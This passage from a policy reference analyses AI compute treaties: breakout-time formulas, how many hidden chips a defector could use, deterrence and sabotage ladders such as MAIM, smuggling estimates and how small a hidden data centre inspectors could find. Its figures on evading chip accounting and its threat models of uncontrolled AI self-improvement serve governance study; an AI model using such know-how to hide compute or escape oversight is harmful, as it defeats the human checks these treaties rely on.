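A proposal published shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi would define the limit by breakout time, which is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the AI that a treaty permits to AI that is gravely dangerous. Gravely dangerous here means that the AI could fully automate its own improvement or let people carry out attacks with biological weapons. Under the proposal, the treaty would keep everyone at least two to three years from that point by adjusting both the best permitted model and the number of chips anyone may hold.

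In the terms used here, breakout time is the absolute formula with the defector starting at the permitted frontier (D = F), solved for time:

B = (C − F) ÷ (n × f × u)

where n is the number of chips the defector can use. With F = 5 × 10^26 and C = 10^28, a breakout time of two years allows a defector about 300,000 chips, and three years allows about 200,000. If C is 10^27, the figures fall to 16,000 and 11,000.

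Those totals include chips that the defector owns lawfully. A party that breaks the treaty can use every chip within reach, so the more declared chips one owner may hold, the fewer hidden chips the treaty can tolerate. If the safe total is 200,000 and an owner may hold 150,000 declared chips, only 50,000 more can be hidden. A government that could seize all the chips on its territory would count as one owner, which rules out a lawful stock like Plan A's.

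Under the proposal, a treaty could permit more capable models in exchange for a lower limit on chips. Permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given chip limit might produce the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's weaker Claude Fable 5 with twice that limit. The formula allows the treaty to halve the safety margin between the permitted frontier and the dangerous level, C, if it halves the chips. If C is 10^28, the permitted frontier could rise from 5 × 10^26 to 5.25 × 10^27, more than tenfold. If C is 10^27, it could rise only to 7.5 × 10^26. Halving the chips therefore permits very little extra capability when the frontier is already near the dangerous level.

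The author believes that, at the current pace, AI able to improve itself without human help is only one to two years away. If so, governments would have to slow progress sharply, and probably undo some of it, to get a breakout time of two to three years. The author would destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but admits that anyone could still start from the best model already free to download.

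That limit now matters. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the day Kimi's weights were released, about six weeks after the summit. Deleting Fable 5.1 would achieve little if anyone could still run an equally capable model. Newer tests place Kimi much further behind, which leaves more room for a rollback, but treaty negotiators would still have to decide which tests to trust.

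Limits also have to change when new methods or models become available. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the treaty body might withdraw the best permitted model and return to the previous one. If a rogue developer released a model above the limit, everyone could start from a more capable one, and the body could restore the breakout time only by reducing the number of chips each owner may hold.

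This approach is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, at a year or more. The deal capped the stock of enriched uranium, the level of enrichment, and the number and type of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The stock and its enrichment correspond roughly to F, and the centrifuges to n. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran declared the deal over in October 2025. The proposal's author blames politics for the collapse, not the idea of a breakout time.

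The author also thinks uranium is easier to predict than AI, because owning half the material for a bomb does not speed up work on the other half. That is true of the amount of material but not of its enrichment. Enriching natural uranium to the 3.67 per cent that the deal allowed takes around 70 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. For Iran too, the last stretch was therefore short, and the deal set its limits well below the dangerous level. AI still differs from uranium in that a half-finished system can help to design the rest.

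### When AI helps to build AI

The best available evidence on this effect comes from METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

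The estimated speed-up is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers that a computer can grade, unlike much research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that what they saw often allowed several interpretations.

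Outsiders may also learn of such changes late. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of mid-July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed little risk of catastrophe. But treaty inspectors would need to know how quickly models were improving their successors, and even reviewers with unusual access could not determine whether the models had crossed that threshold.

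The formulas in this reference assume that a chip contributes the same amount of progress at every point in the climb. If AI helps more as it improves, the last stretch goes faster. Suppose, for illustration, that each hidden chip's contribution rises steadily from 1 at the permitted frontier to G at the dangerous level. The breakout time then shrinks by the factor

ln G ÷ (G − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

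| Speed-up at the dangerous level (G) | Three-year breakout becomes | Two-year breakout becomes | Chips that keep the breakout at three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 36 months | 24 months | 200,000 |
| 2 | 25 months | 17 months | 140,000 |
| 4 | 17 months | 11 months | 93,000 |
| 10 | 9 months | 6 months | 51,000 |

At G = 4, the first half of the climb takes 11 months and the second half takes under 6. Inspectors who found the project halfway through the climb would have about a third of the total time left.

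The September proposal allows for this by aiming high. Its author would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one and get four months, because governments need about a year to react. In this model, a three-year plan leaves at least a year if G stays below about 6.7, and a two-year plan does so if G stays below 3.5. If AI has already doubled the pace at one company before it can do research alone, a final speed-up of 3.5 is easy to imagine. The evidence therefore favours the three-year target, but may not justify confidence in it.

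A hidden project might get less help from AI than Anthropic does. AI assistants run on chips too, so a project with 25,000 chips would have to split them between training and running assistants. It would also have fewer researchers to direct the work. But METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration over the next year. It understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon.

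AI help also affects the relative measure. Before a treaty, it tends to widen the starting gap, because the leader has the best assistants. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound into better algorithms in this way, and 祁 thinks this is already one reason for the renewed American lead. Once the treaty freezes the frontier, lawful developers can no longer turn faster research into more capable models, but a defector can. If AI help doubled what each hidden chip achieved, the defector in the example would need about 13,000 chips instead of 25,000 to overtake. The defector could get much of that help from the permitted frontier models, if the treaty lets anyone rent them.

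### How the gap shapes what governments want

The size of the gap also affects which treaty governments will accept. Finke studies how an agreement to cap training compute should end, assuming that the NATO countries and China sign it and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. A cap needs a relaxation condition, which is a test for when the parties may raise it. Finke judges possible tests by accuracy (whether they track the real risk), verifiability (whether everyone can check them), sovereignty (whether they leave states free to change their minds) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used them successfully).

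Finke argues that the choice may depend heavily on the gap at the time of signing. If the leading state cares mostly about reducing risk, a larger lead lets it favour accuracy over verifiability and precedent. It can wait for a subtle judgement that AI has become safe, because a rival far behind is unlikely to exploit the delay. With a seven-month lead and signatories who fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s, he ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking is qualitative, and he doesn't calculate how it would change with a lead of three or twelve months. On his reasoning, a smaller gap would move verifiability up the list, and the relative measure also becomes stricter as the gap closes.

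Finke also applies the relative measure to treaty law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, under narrow conditions. Finke thinks a likely example would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have. In this example, the outsider's AI need not be dangerous.

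Finke has the same fear in mind when he sets the notice period, the time between a state's announcement that it will leave the treaty and its release. He imagines a non-signatory that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Signatories should have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

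Suppose the limit is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the newcomer has 100,000 H100-equivalents. After four months of construction, the newcomer needs nearly four more months to complete a training run of that size. A signatory that gives notice when construction starts can begin its own run at the same time as the newcomer, starting from a better model and probably with more chips. This margin is adequate as long as the newcomer has to gain capability through training.

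A newcomer that had stolen the leading model, or downloaded one close to it, would catch up before it had built anything, so four months could be too long for the signatories to stay bound by the treaty. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot predict or prevent a build-up of chips outside the treaty, and that construction times will not fall. He does not account for faster research. If research doubled in speed, four months would bring as much progress as eight months did before, which is more than the seven-month lead he starts from.

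## What changes when the treaty relies on deterrence?

Governments can enforce a limit on chips by denial, which means finding a secret project and stopping it before it succeeds, or by deterrence, which means making cheating not worth the risk because others would respond. Denial requires inspectors to find the chips in time, but it works even on a government that doesn't care about the consequences. Deterrence can work even if inspectors sometimes miss a project, but only if the government tempted to cheat expects a response and fears it.

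In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. The consequences he considered were the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, its military steps to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, and any steps beyond that.

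His condition fits in one line. Let q be the chance that others stop the project in time, V what the defector gains if it succeeds and K what it loses if it is caught. Cheating doesn't pay when q × K is larger than (1 − q) × V, which means

q > V ÷ (V + K)

If the penalty for getting caught is a tenth of the gain from success, others have to stop 91 per cent of such projects. If the penalty equals the gain, they have to stop half, and if it is nine times the gain, only 10 per cent. A harsher penalty can therefore make up for weaker inspection, but only if the gain is small enough for a penalty to outweigh it.

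### The Nitze test

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in December 1987 to eliminate land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A week later, President Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, told the National Press Club that Washington wanted to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond, and that this ability would deter the Soviets from cheating. A copy of the speech accompanies the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). In the better-known wording, which Ford (2009) attributes to Nitze in *FMCT Verification*, the response should "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

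Nitze told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 1988 that no system could find every missile (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). In a speech to the Press Club, he argued that hidden missiles would have little military value because the Soviets could not test them, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing. The United States would also keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe. The treaty's limit was zero, but the Americans could tolerate a few hidden missiles because they had other weapons to respond with.

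A larger tolerance also made inspection easier. Analysts who later studied aerial inspection treated 50 hidden launchers for the SS-20, the main Soviet missile of this type, as militarily significant. If each flight had a 1 per cent chance of spotting any of the 50, then 229 flights would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the Soviets had hidden only five, the same number of flights would have about a 20 per cent chance.

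Some American officials thought the tolerance was already too generous. A newspaper article in the same CIA file describes a Pentagon dispute over whether the treaty would let Moscow keep a large covert force. The dispute was partly about the size of the opening stock, which the Soviets had declared to be 650 missiles.

Hidden chips would be harder to neutralise in the way Nitze described. They need electricity and skilled staff, but a project can train and test a model indoors. The closest equivalent to a flight test might be the first use of the finished model, when it would be too late to respond.

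Nitze's test became the American standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says that Washington has judged treaties effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. A paraphrase from the Carnegie Endowment (2020) makes the standard explicitly relative, because the warning has to come before the cheating party gains a strategic advantage. Secretary of State James Baker later added that a treaty should also make it possible to detect patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk. With chips, such a pattern could add up quickly. Five unexplained gaps of 5,000 chips would total the 25,000 that the example defector needs to overtake a frozen frontier in a year.

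The IAEA's test is absolute because most of the states it inspects have no nuclear weapons, and its job is to prevent the first one. Ford estimated in 2009 that China had 200 to 300 weapons and thought that secret material for 30 more would not entirely upset the balance. But in Iran, enough uranium for one bomb would matter a great deal. The agency also has no arsenal to answer a violation with, so the absolute test depends on catching a diversion early.

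In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and that Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. After that, governments greatly strengthened the system, and Baker knows of no major failure of its strongest form.

The United States detected Russia's violation of the INF Treaty but could not reverse it. Inspections ended in 2001, and in 2013 the United States began accusing Russia, in meetings, of breaking the treaty. Russia kept denying it, and press reports indicated that it had begun to deploy the banned missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The United States left the treaty in August 2019 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt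 from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls effective response "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes".

Critics had warned of this from the start. In December 1987, the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* criticized Washington for not responding to earlier Soviet violations and quoted Ikle's prediction that democracies would find it politically difficult to react.

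### The response window

In the formulas, T has to cover the whole time until the response takes effect, including the time inspectors need to establish that a gap is a violation and the time governments need to agree on what to do.

If the frontier is frozen, cutting T from a year to three months quadruples both example numbers, because the defector must do the same computing in a quarter of the time. The table also includes a six-year window, roughly the time between the first US complaints about Russia's missile and the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty.

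| Response window T | Chips to overtake a frozen frontier | Chips to overtake a frontier growing by 10^27 a year | Chips to reach danger at 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4,200 | 68,000 | 105,000 |
| 1 year | 25,000 | 89,000 | 630,000 |
| 3 months | 100,000 | 165,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 month | 300,000 | 370,000 | 7.5 million |

If governments argued over an AI violation for as long as they argued over the missile, 4,200 hidden chips would be enough to take the lead. A faster response raises the number of chips needed, but by less when the frontier is growing, because the defector then spends most of a year's work keeping pace.

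Sabotage that only slows a project lowers u, the share of a chip's speed achieved in real use. Cutting a hidden project's utilisation from 50 to 25 per cent doubles the number of chips it needs under both measures. Destroying some of the chips at the start has a similar but usually smaller effect. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. A defector that lost 11 per cent of its chips would need about 710,000 to reach danger, up from 630,000.

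A saboteur also needs to know where the project is. A gap in the ledger shows which country has lost track of its chips but not which building they are in. That may be enough to support deterrence by punishment, such as sanctions, but not deterrence by denial, because governments can't stop a training run until they find it.

### Answering by catching up

Governments that cannot find the hidden chips, or will not risk attacking them, can lift their own restraints and train larger models until they erase the violator's lead. This is what Ikle meant by restoring the position that would have existed without an agreement. The amount of hidden compute a treaty can tolerate under the relative measure therefore depends on how many lawful chips those governments can use to respond.

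Suppose the others discover the project after a time a and want to draw level within a further time b. They switch R lawful chips to training, starting from a frozen frontier, while the defector's chips keep running. The largest hidden stock they can catch is

N = (R × b + (F − D) ÷ (f × u)) ÷ (a + b)

The second term is the starting gap measured in chip-years, or about 25,000 in the example. If discovery takes a year and catching up may take three months, the numbers are:

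| Lawful chips switched to training | Largest hidden stock they can catch | Hidden chips that reach 10^28 in the same 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 220,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 million | 2 million | 500,000 |

This model is optimistic about the lawful parties' response, because it assumes their chips all switch at once and work together perfectly. A reserve of a million chips raises the relative tolerance elevenfold and leaves the absolute number unchanged. Once the reserve exceeds about 2.4 million chips, the absolute number is lower than the relative tolerance. With a reserve of ten million, the lawful parties could overtake a defector with two million hidden chips, but the defector would have reached the dangerous level less than four months after starting.

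The response also reduces the safety margin. To catch up with a defector that has 220,000 chips, the lawful parties would raise their frontier from 5 × 10^26 to about 4.4 × 10^27, almost half the dangerous level. Threatening to do this might deter a rival that wants a lead, but doing it would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states instead sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival can use it to dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. They think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to attack and a superpower would not accept a large disadvantage in AI.

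Their ladder of responses begins with spying on developers. A state could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power. If those failed, it could bomb the site or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, they argue, because it would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

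Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on this ladder in advance, build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They think inspections would help states leave ordinary AI services alone. They doubt that a moratorium could work without verification and the threat of force. They see the standoff as a way to buy time and encourage states to accept inspections.

A state would sabotage a rival's AI project mostly for a relative reason, because it fears the rival's lead. Hendrycks has suggested a red line that is closer to absolute: an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. This would be alarming whoever did it. If each copy filled 16 H100s, as in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, 5,000 copies would occupy 80,000 chips. A project with 25,000 hidden chips might therefore pull ahead of a frozen frontier without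 being able to cross this red line, although more efficient models would need fewer chips.

Critics doubt that a state could tell when a rival had crossed the line. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor signs of progress on their own, and that better algorithms can surprise a rival, as DeepSeek-R1 did. A state might mistake a new cloud service for a secret project and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough. Both sides would have a reason to strike early, since each would know that the other might strike first. The spying needed to avoid such mistakes could also cause a crisis, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may steal its methods too.

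Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that MAIM adds inspections and agreed steps that make a mistaken attack less likely. This answers the objection that MAIM creates the danger, but not the objection that it depends on observations nobody can yet make. Under a treaty, a ledger of chips would provide some of those observations, though it would not reveal a new algorithm.

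A red line at full automation of AI research would be hard to enforce. MIRI expects AI to take over research gradually, which would let a state advance in steps too small to justify an attack. If the last stage were fast, a rival that waited for full automation would have almost no time to attack. MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A significant quantity of hidden compute could serve as such a line.

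Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear reply, without saying how devastating, and no rival seems keen to test that threshold. The argument is fair for the response, which governments can leave vague, but inspectors still need a numerical threshold for reporting a gap.

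Analysts also disagree about whether sabotage would work. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and a co-author, lists four problems that nuclear deterrence did not share: unclear red lines, limited visibility, difficulty identifying the attacker and uncertainty about retaliation. MIRI reports that in a small number of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr make the more basic objection that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

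The RAND objection is that K in the earlier condition is too small. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying an attacker, because the sabotage removes the threat. They add that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project, because a state that insists on racing has to spend money on protection, and other states can take its refusal to be inspected as a warning. This supports MAIM as a way to slow a project, but a delay does little to deter a government that expects to win everything at the end. To raise K, other states would have to threaten targets beyond the project, and MIRI warns that this shift from denial to punishment would bring a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

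### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A applies a similar threat to the lawful chips that would pile up during the slowdown. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side could ensure that those chips were destroyed if the deal collapsed.

In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its sites against the other, but each could wreck its own sites before the other seized them. Both would then return to smaller stocks of chips, agreed in advance and roughly in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. One author argues that more distant sites would increase the chance of a war over them, or of one side keeping its chips.

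The destruction would have to be very fast. By the earlier estimate, 300 million lawful chips could take the example defector to the dangerous level in 18 hours, too quickly for diplomats to confer. It would also have to be almost complete. If 1 per cent of those chips survived under one country's control, those three million could take it to the same level in about eleven weeks. MIRI's doubts about how much hardware a saboteur can reach apply less strongly here, since an owner can install the charges itself. But the owner would have to be willing to destroy some of the most valuable property in its economy, which is one reason Davidson would rather not build such a system.

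This threat does not directly address hidden chips, and if both sides carried it out, those chips would matter more. Suppose one side has hidden 500,000 chips, which is 0.25 per cent of a lawful stock of 200 million. If each side falls back to an agreed stock of two million, the cheat has 25 per cent more than its rival. If each falls back to 500,000, it has twice as many. Drafters who rely on this threat should therefore set the relative tolerance against the stocks that would remain after a collapse, which may be a hundredth of the lawful stock.

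### Dangers that retaliation cannot prevent

Deterrence best supports the relative measure when two rivals each have large lawful stocks, fear losing the lead and can hurt each other. If the treaty freezes the frontier far below the dangerous level, a defector gains little from a modest lead, and even sanctions or the end of the treaty might outweigh that gain. The others can also catch up before the lead becomes decisive. Drafters can then tolerate more hidden chips than the simple overtaking formula implies, as Nitze could tolerate some hidden missiles.

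The threat of retaliation cannot prevent accidents. A government that loses control of its AI did not intend to, and punishing it would not bring the AI back under control. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that fear of a rival could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A government that expects sabotage of its secret project also has a reason to hurry, and might skip safety tests that would slow it down.

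Engineered pandemics raise a similar problem, because an infection would spread while other governments were still working out who had released it. Fear of retaliation might deter a state, but it might not deter a terrorist group, which would perhaps need only a stolen model and enough chips to run it.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation rather than deterrence for terrorists and small rogue states. They say MAIM requires that only rational actors hold destabilising AI, so states must track chips and keep them from these groups. As with nuclear weapons, their strategy combines deterrence between the great powers with a limit on everyone else's capability. That limit needs an absolute measure, because a terrorist's model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

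Deterrence fails, even between great powers, if the cheating state can end its rival's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI-enabled weapons that might do this, including ways to track submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or shoot down an incoming strike. Before a state had such a weapon, the prize V might still be so large that q would have to be close to 100 per cent to deter it, which amounts to denial.

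The level at which AI could produce such a weapon is therefore dangerous in its own right, though it would be higher against a rival with better defences. If that level were 10^27 rather than 10^28, about 46,000 hidden chips could reach it in 15 months. That is about a fifth of the 220,000 hidden chips that the others could catch up with using a reserve of a million lawful chips.

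## Can chip accounting meet the tolerance that each measure sets?

Inspectors can state the limit of their accuracy as a number of chips or as a share of the total. The choice matters because the world's stock is growing fast. The absolute measure fixes the number, so a tolerance of 100,000 chips is 0.5 per cent of a stock of 20 million but only 0.05 per cent of a stock of 200 million. An inspectorate that always accounted for 99.5 per cent of chips would just meet that tolerance with a stock of 20 million. With 200 million, it would leave a million chips unaccounted for, ten times the tolerance.

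### When a percentage works

The relative measure can work as a roughly constant percentage, but only if the permitted frontier grows along with lawful compute. Let S be the lawful stock and k the share of it that the treaty allows to push the frontier forward. Then P = k × S × f × u, and the number of chips a defector needs to overtake becomes

N = k × S + (F − D) ÷ (f × u × T)

If k is 0.5 per cent, with the usual starting gap and one year to cheat, the tolerance is about 125,000 chips when S is 20 million and a little over a million when S is 200 million, or 0.6 and 0.5 per cent of the stock. Inspectors whose errors grow in proportion to the stock can keep meeting that tolerance. If the stock grows faster than P, k falls and so does the percentage. If the frontier is frozen, k is zero and only the second term is left, which is 25,000 chips whatever the size of the stock.

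The faster the chip stock grows, the faster a fixed tolerance shrinks as a share of it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the group that wrote *AI 2040*, projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that pace, a fixed tolerance halves as a share of the stock about every ten months. The tolerance itself also falls as algorithms improve. The table combines the projected growth in the stock with the threefold annual gain in algorithms, starting from a stock of 20 million chips and the example's tolerance of 630,000.

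| Years into the treaty | World stock | Chips to reach the dangerous level in a year | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 630,000 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 45 million | 210,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 101 million | 70,000 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 228 million | 23,000 | 0.01% |

This is the worst case for an absolute tolerance, because it assumes the treaty limits neither chip production nor algorithm research. If a treaty limited both, the tolerance inspectors must meet would stay close to the one in the top row.

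Some accounting errors don't grow with the stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory, because three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines, and nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today. If that works, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. Any chips they missed then would become a smaller share of a growing stock, so the error would matter less each year under the relative measure but not under the absolute one.

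Hidden chips also wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of heavy use, and asked how a secret project would replace them. If a hidden stock shrank steadily to nothing over five years, it would do half the work it would have done intact. A defector would then need about 250,000 chips at the start to reach 10^28 before the last one failed. By the same calculation, about 10,000 would be enough to overtake a frontier frozen at 5 × 10^26. The commenter gave no source for the five-year figure, and chips run less heavily might last longer.

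### What outsiders know about the stock

The best public count of who owns AI chips comes from Epoch AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder is traceable, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

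A treaty would need to establish where chips are, and an inspector can't tell that from knowing who owns them. Epoch's public research has identified the facilities that hold only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or about 15 per cent. Governments could find far more with sales records, declarations and a right of entry, since Epoch was looking for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images.

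A million unaccounted-for chips would exceed every example tolerance in this reference. But they would not all be in one country, and a defector could use only those within its reach. Koopmanschap and Barten use one million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and most governments' hidden clusters would be much smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the 20.2 million as a number of chips, while the tolerances here are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling report estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3 per cent of the world's compute, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The two totals are close enough that either works for a rough percentage, but both are now out of date. If the stock has kept growing 2.25-fold a year, it is about 46 million H100-equivalents in December 2026, and the 630,000 chips in the absolute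 example have fallen from about 3 per cent of it to 1.4 per cent.

These counts leave out phones, laptops and other consumer devices, which is probably safe if a treaty's cap is high. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that a cheat would have to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which no government could do in secret. If the number of devices needed falls in proportion to the size of the run, a run a hundred times smaller would take 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of them, so the exemption is less safe under a very strict cap. Plan A would revisit the exemption if production of consumer hardware looked set to double.

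### The smuggled chips

Smuggling could make an opening count very uncertain. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 comes from two separate calculations.

Epoch's researchers estimated chip smuggling by first adding up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing capacity, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations. The researchers then guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that the cases represent between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with 25 per cent as the middle value. Before any discount for doubtful cases, 80 per cent would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents and 10 per cent would imply 2.8 million. With the discounts,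 the median estimate is about 530,000.

The other calculation multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch combined the two results into its median of 660,000. This also narrowed the range, because errors in independent estimates partly cancel. But several of the same cases appear in both estimates, so they are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty may be wider than the published range. Two other estimates, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the publication ChinaTalk, are somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch's. Epoch modelled part of its grey-market calculation on the think tank's.

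In one of the two large cases, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch cites, but Nvidia's inspection of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's model allows that none of them may have reached China. An inspector who found the same gap would have a remainder more than four times the strict tolerance of 25,000 H100-equivalents, but no proof that anyone had cheated.

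Counting pieces instead of computing capacity would have hidden much of the growth in smuggling:

| Epoch AI's median estimates | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Each entry is the median of its own simulation, so the yearly figures don't add up exactly. The average smuggled chip had a little less computing capacity than an H100 in 2024 and 1.7 times the capacity of an H100 in 2025, because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer models. A tolerance of 25,000 H100-equivalents would be about 27,000 chips of the 2024 mixture or 15,000 of the 2025 mixture. If a treaty set its tolerance as a number of chips, it would allow more computing capacity with every new generation of chip.

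No newer total has replaced Epoch's. In September, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a study based on Chinese government records and trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. This confirms that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese buyers, but 56 chips are too few to change an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

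The range for smuggled chips runs from just below 310,000, the number that would overtake a loosely capped frontier, to more than twice 630,000, the number that would reach the dangerous level. The two ends differ by 1.3 million chips, double the absolute tolerance. From this range alone, inspectors could not tell whether the smuggled stock was significant under the absolute measure. Under a frozen frontier they would know that it was, because even the low end is more than eleven times the tolerance in that case.

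### How small a site inspectors can find

Inspectors can also look for the buildings that house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, if nobody was trying to hide them. Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and has to shed all of that as heat, which makes it look different from other buildings of its size. Detection gets sharply worse below that size, because the sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt.

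Inspectors probably can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to hide them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of openly available data, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. That analysis shows that sites of this size can be detected but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. The range for deliberately hidden sites is even less certain, because researchers have studied it less. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that the search goes ahead as planned, and they don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

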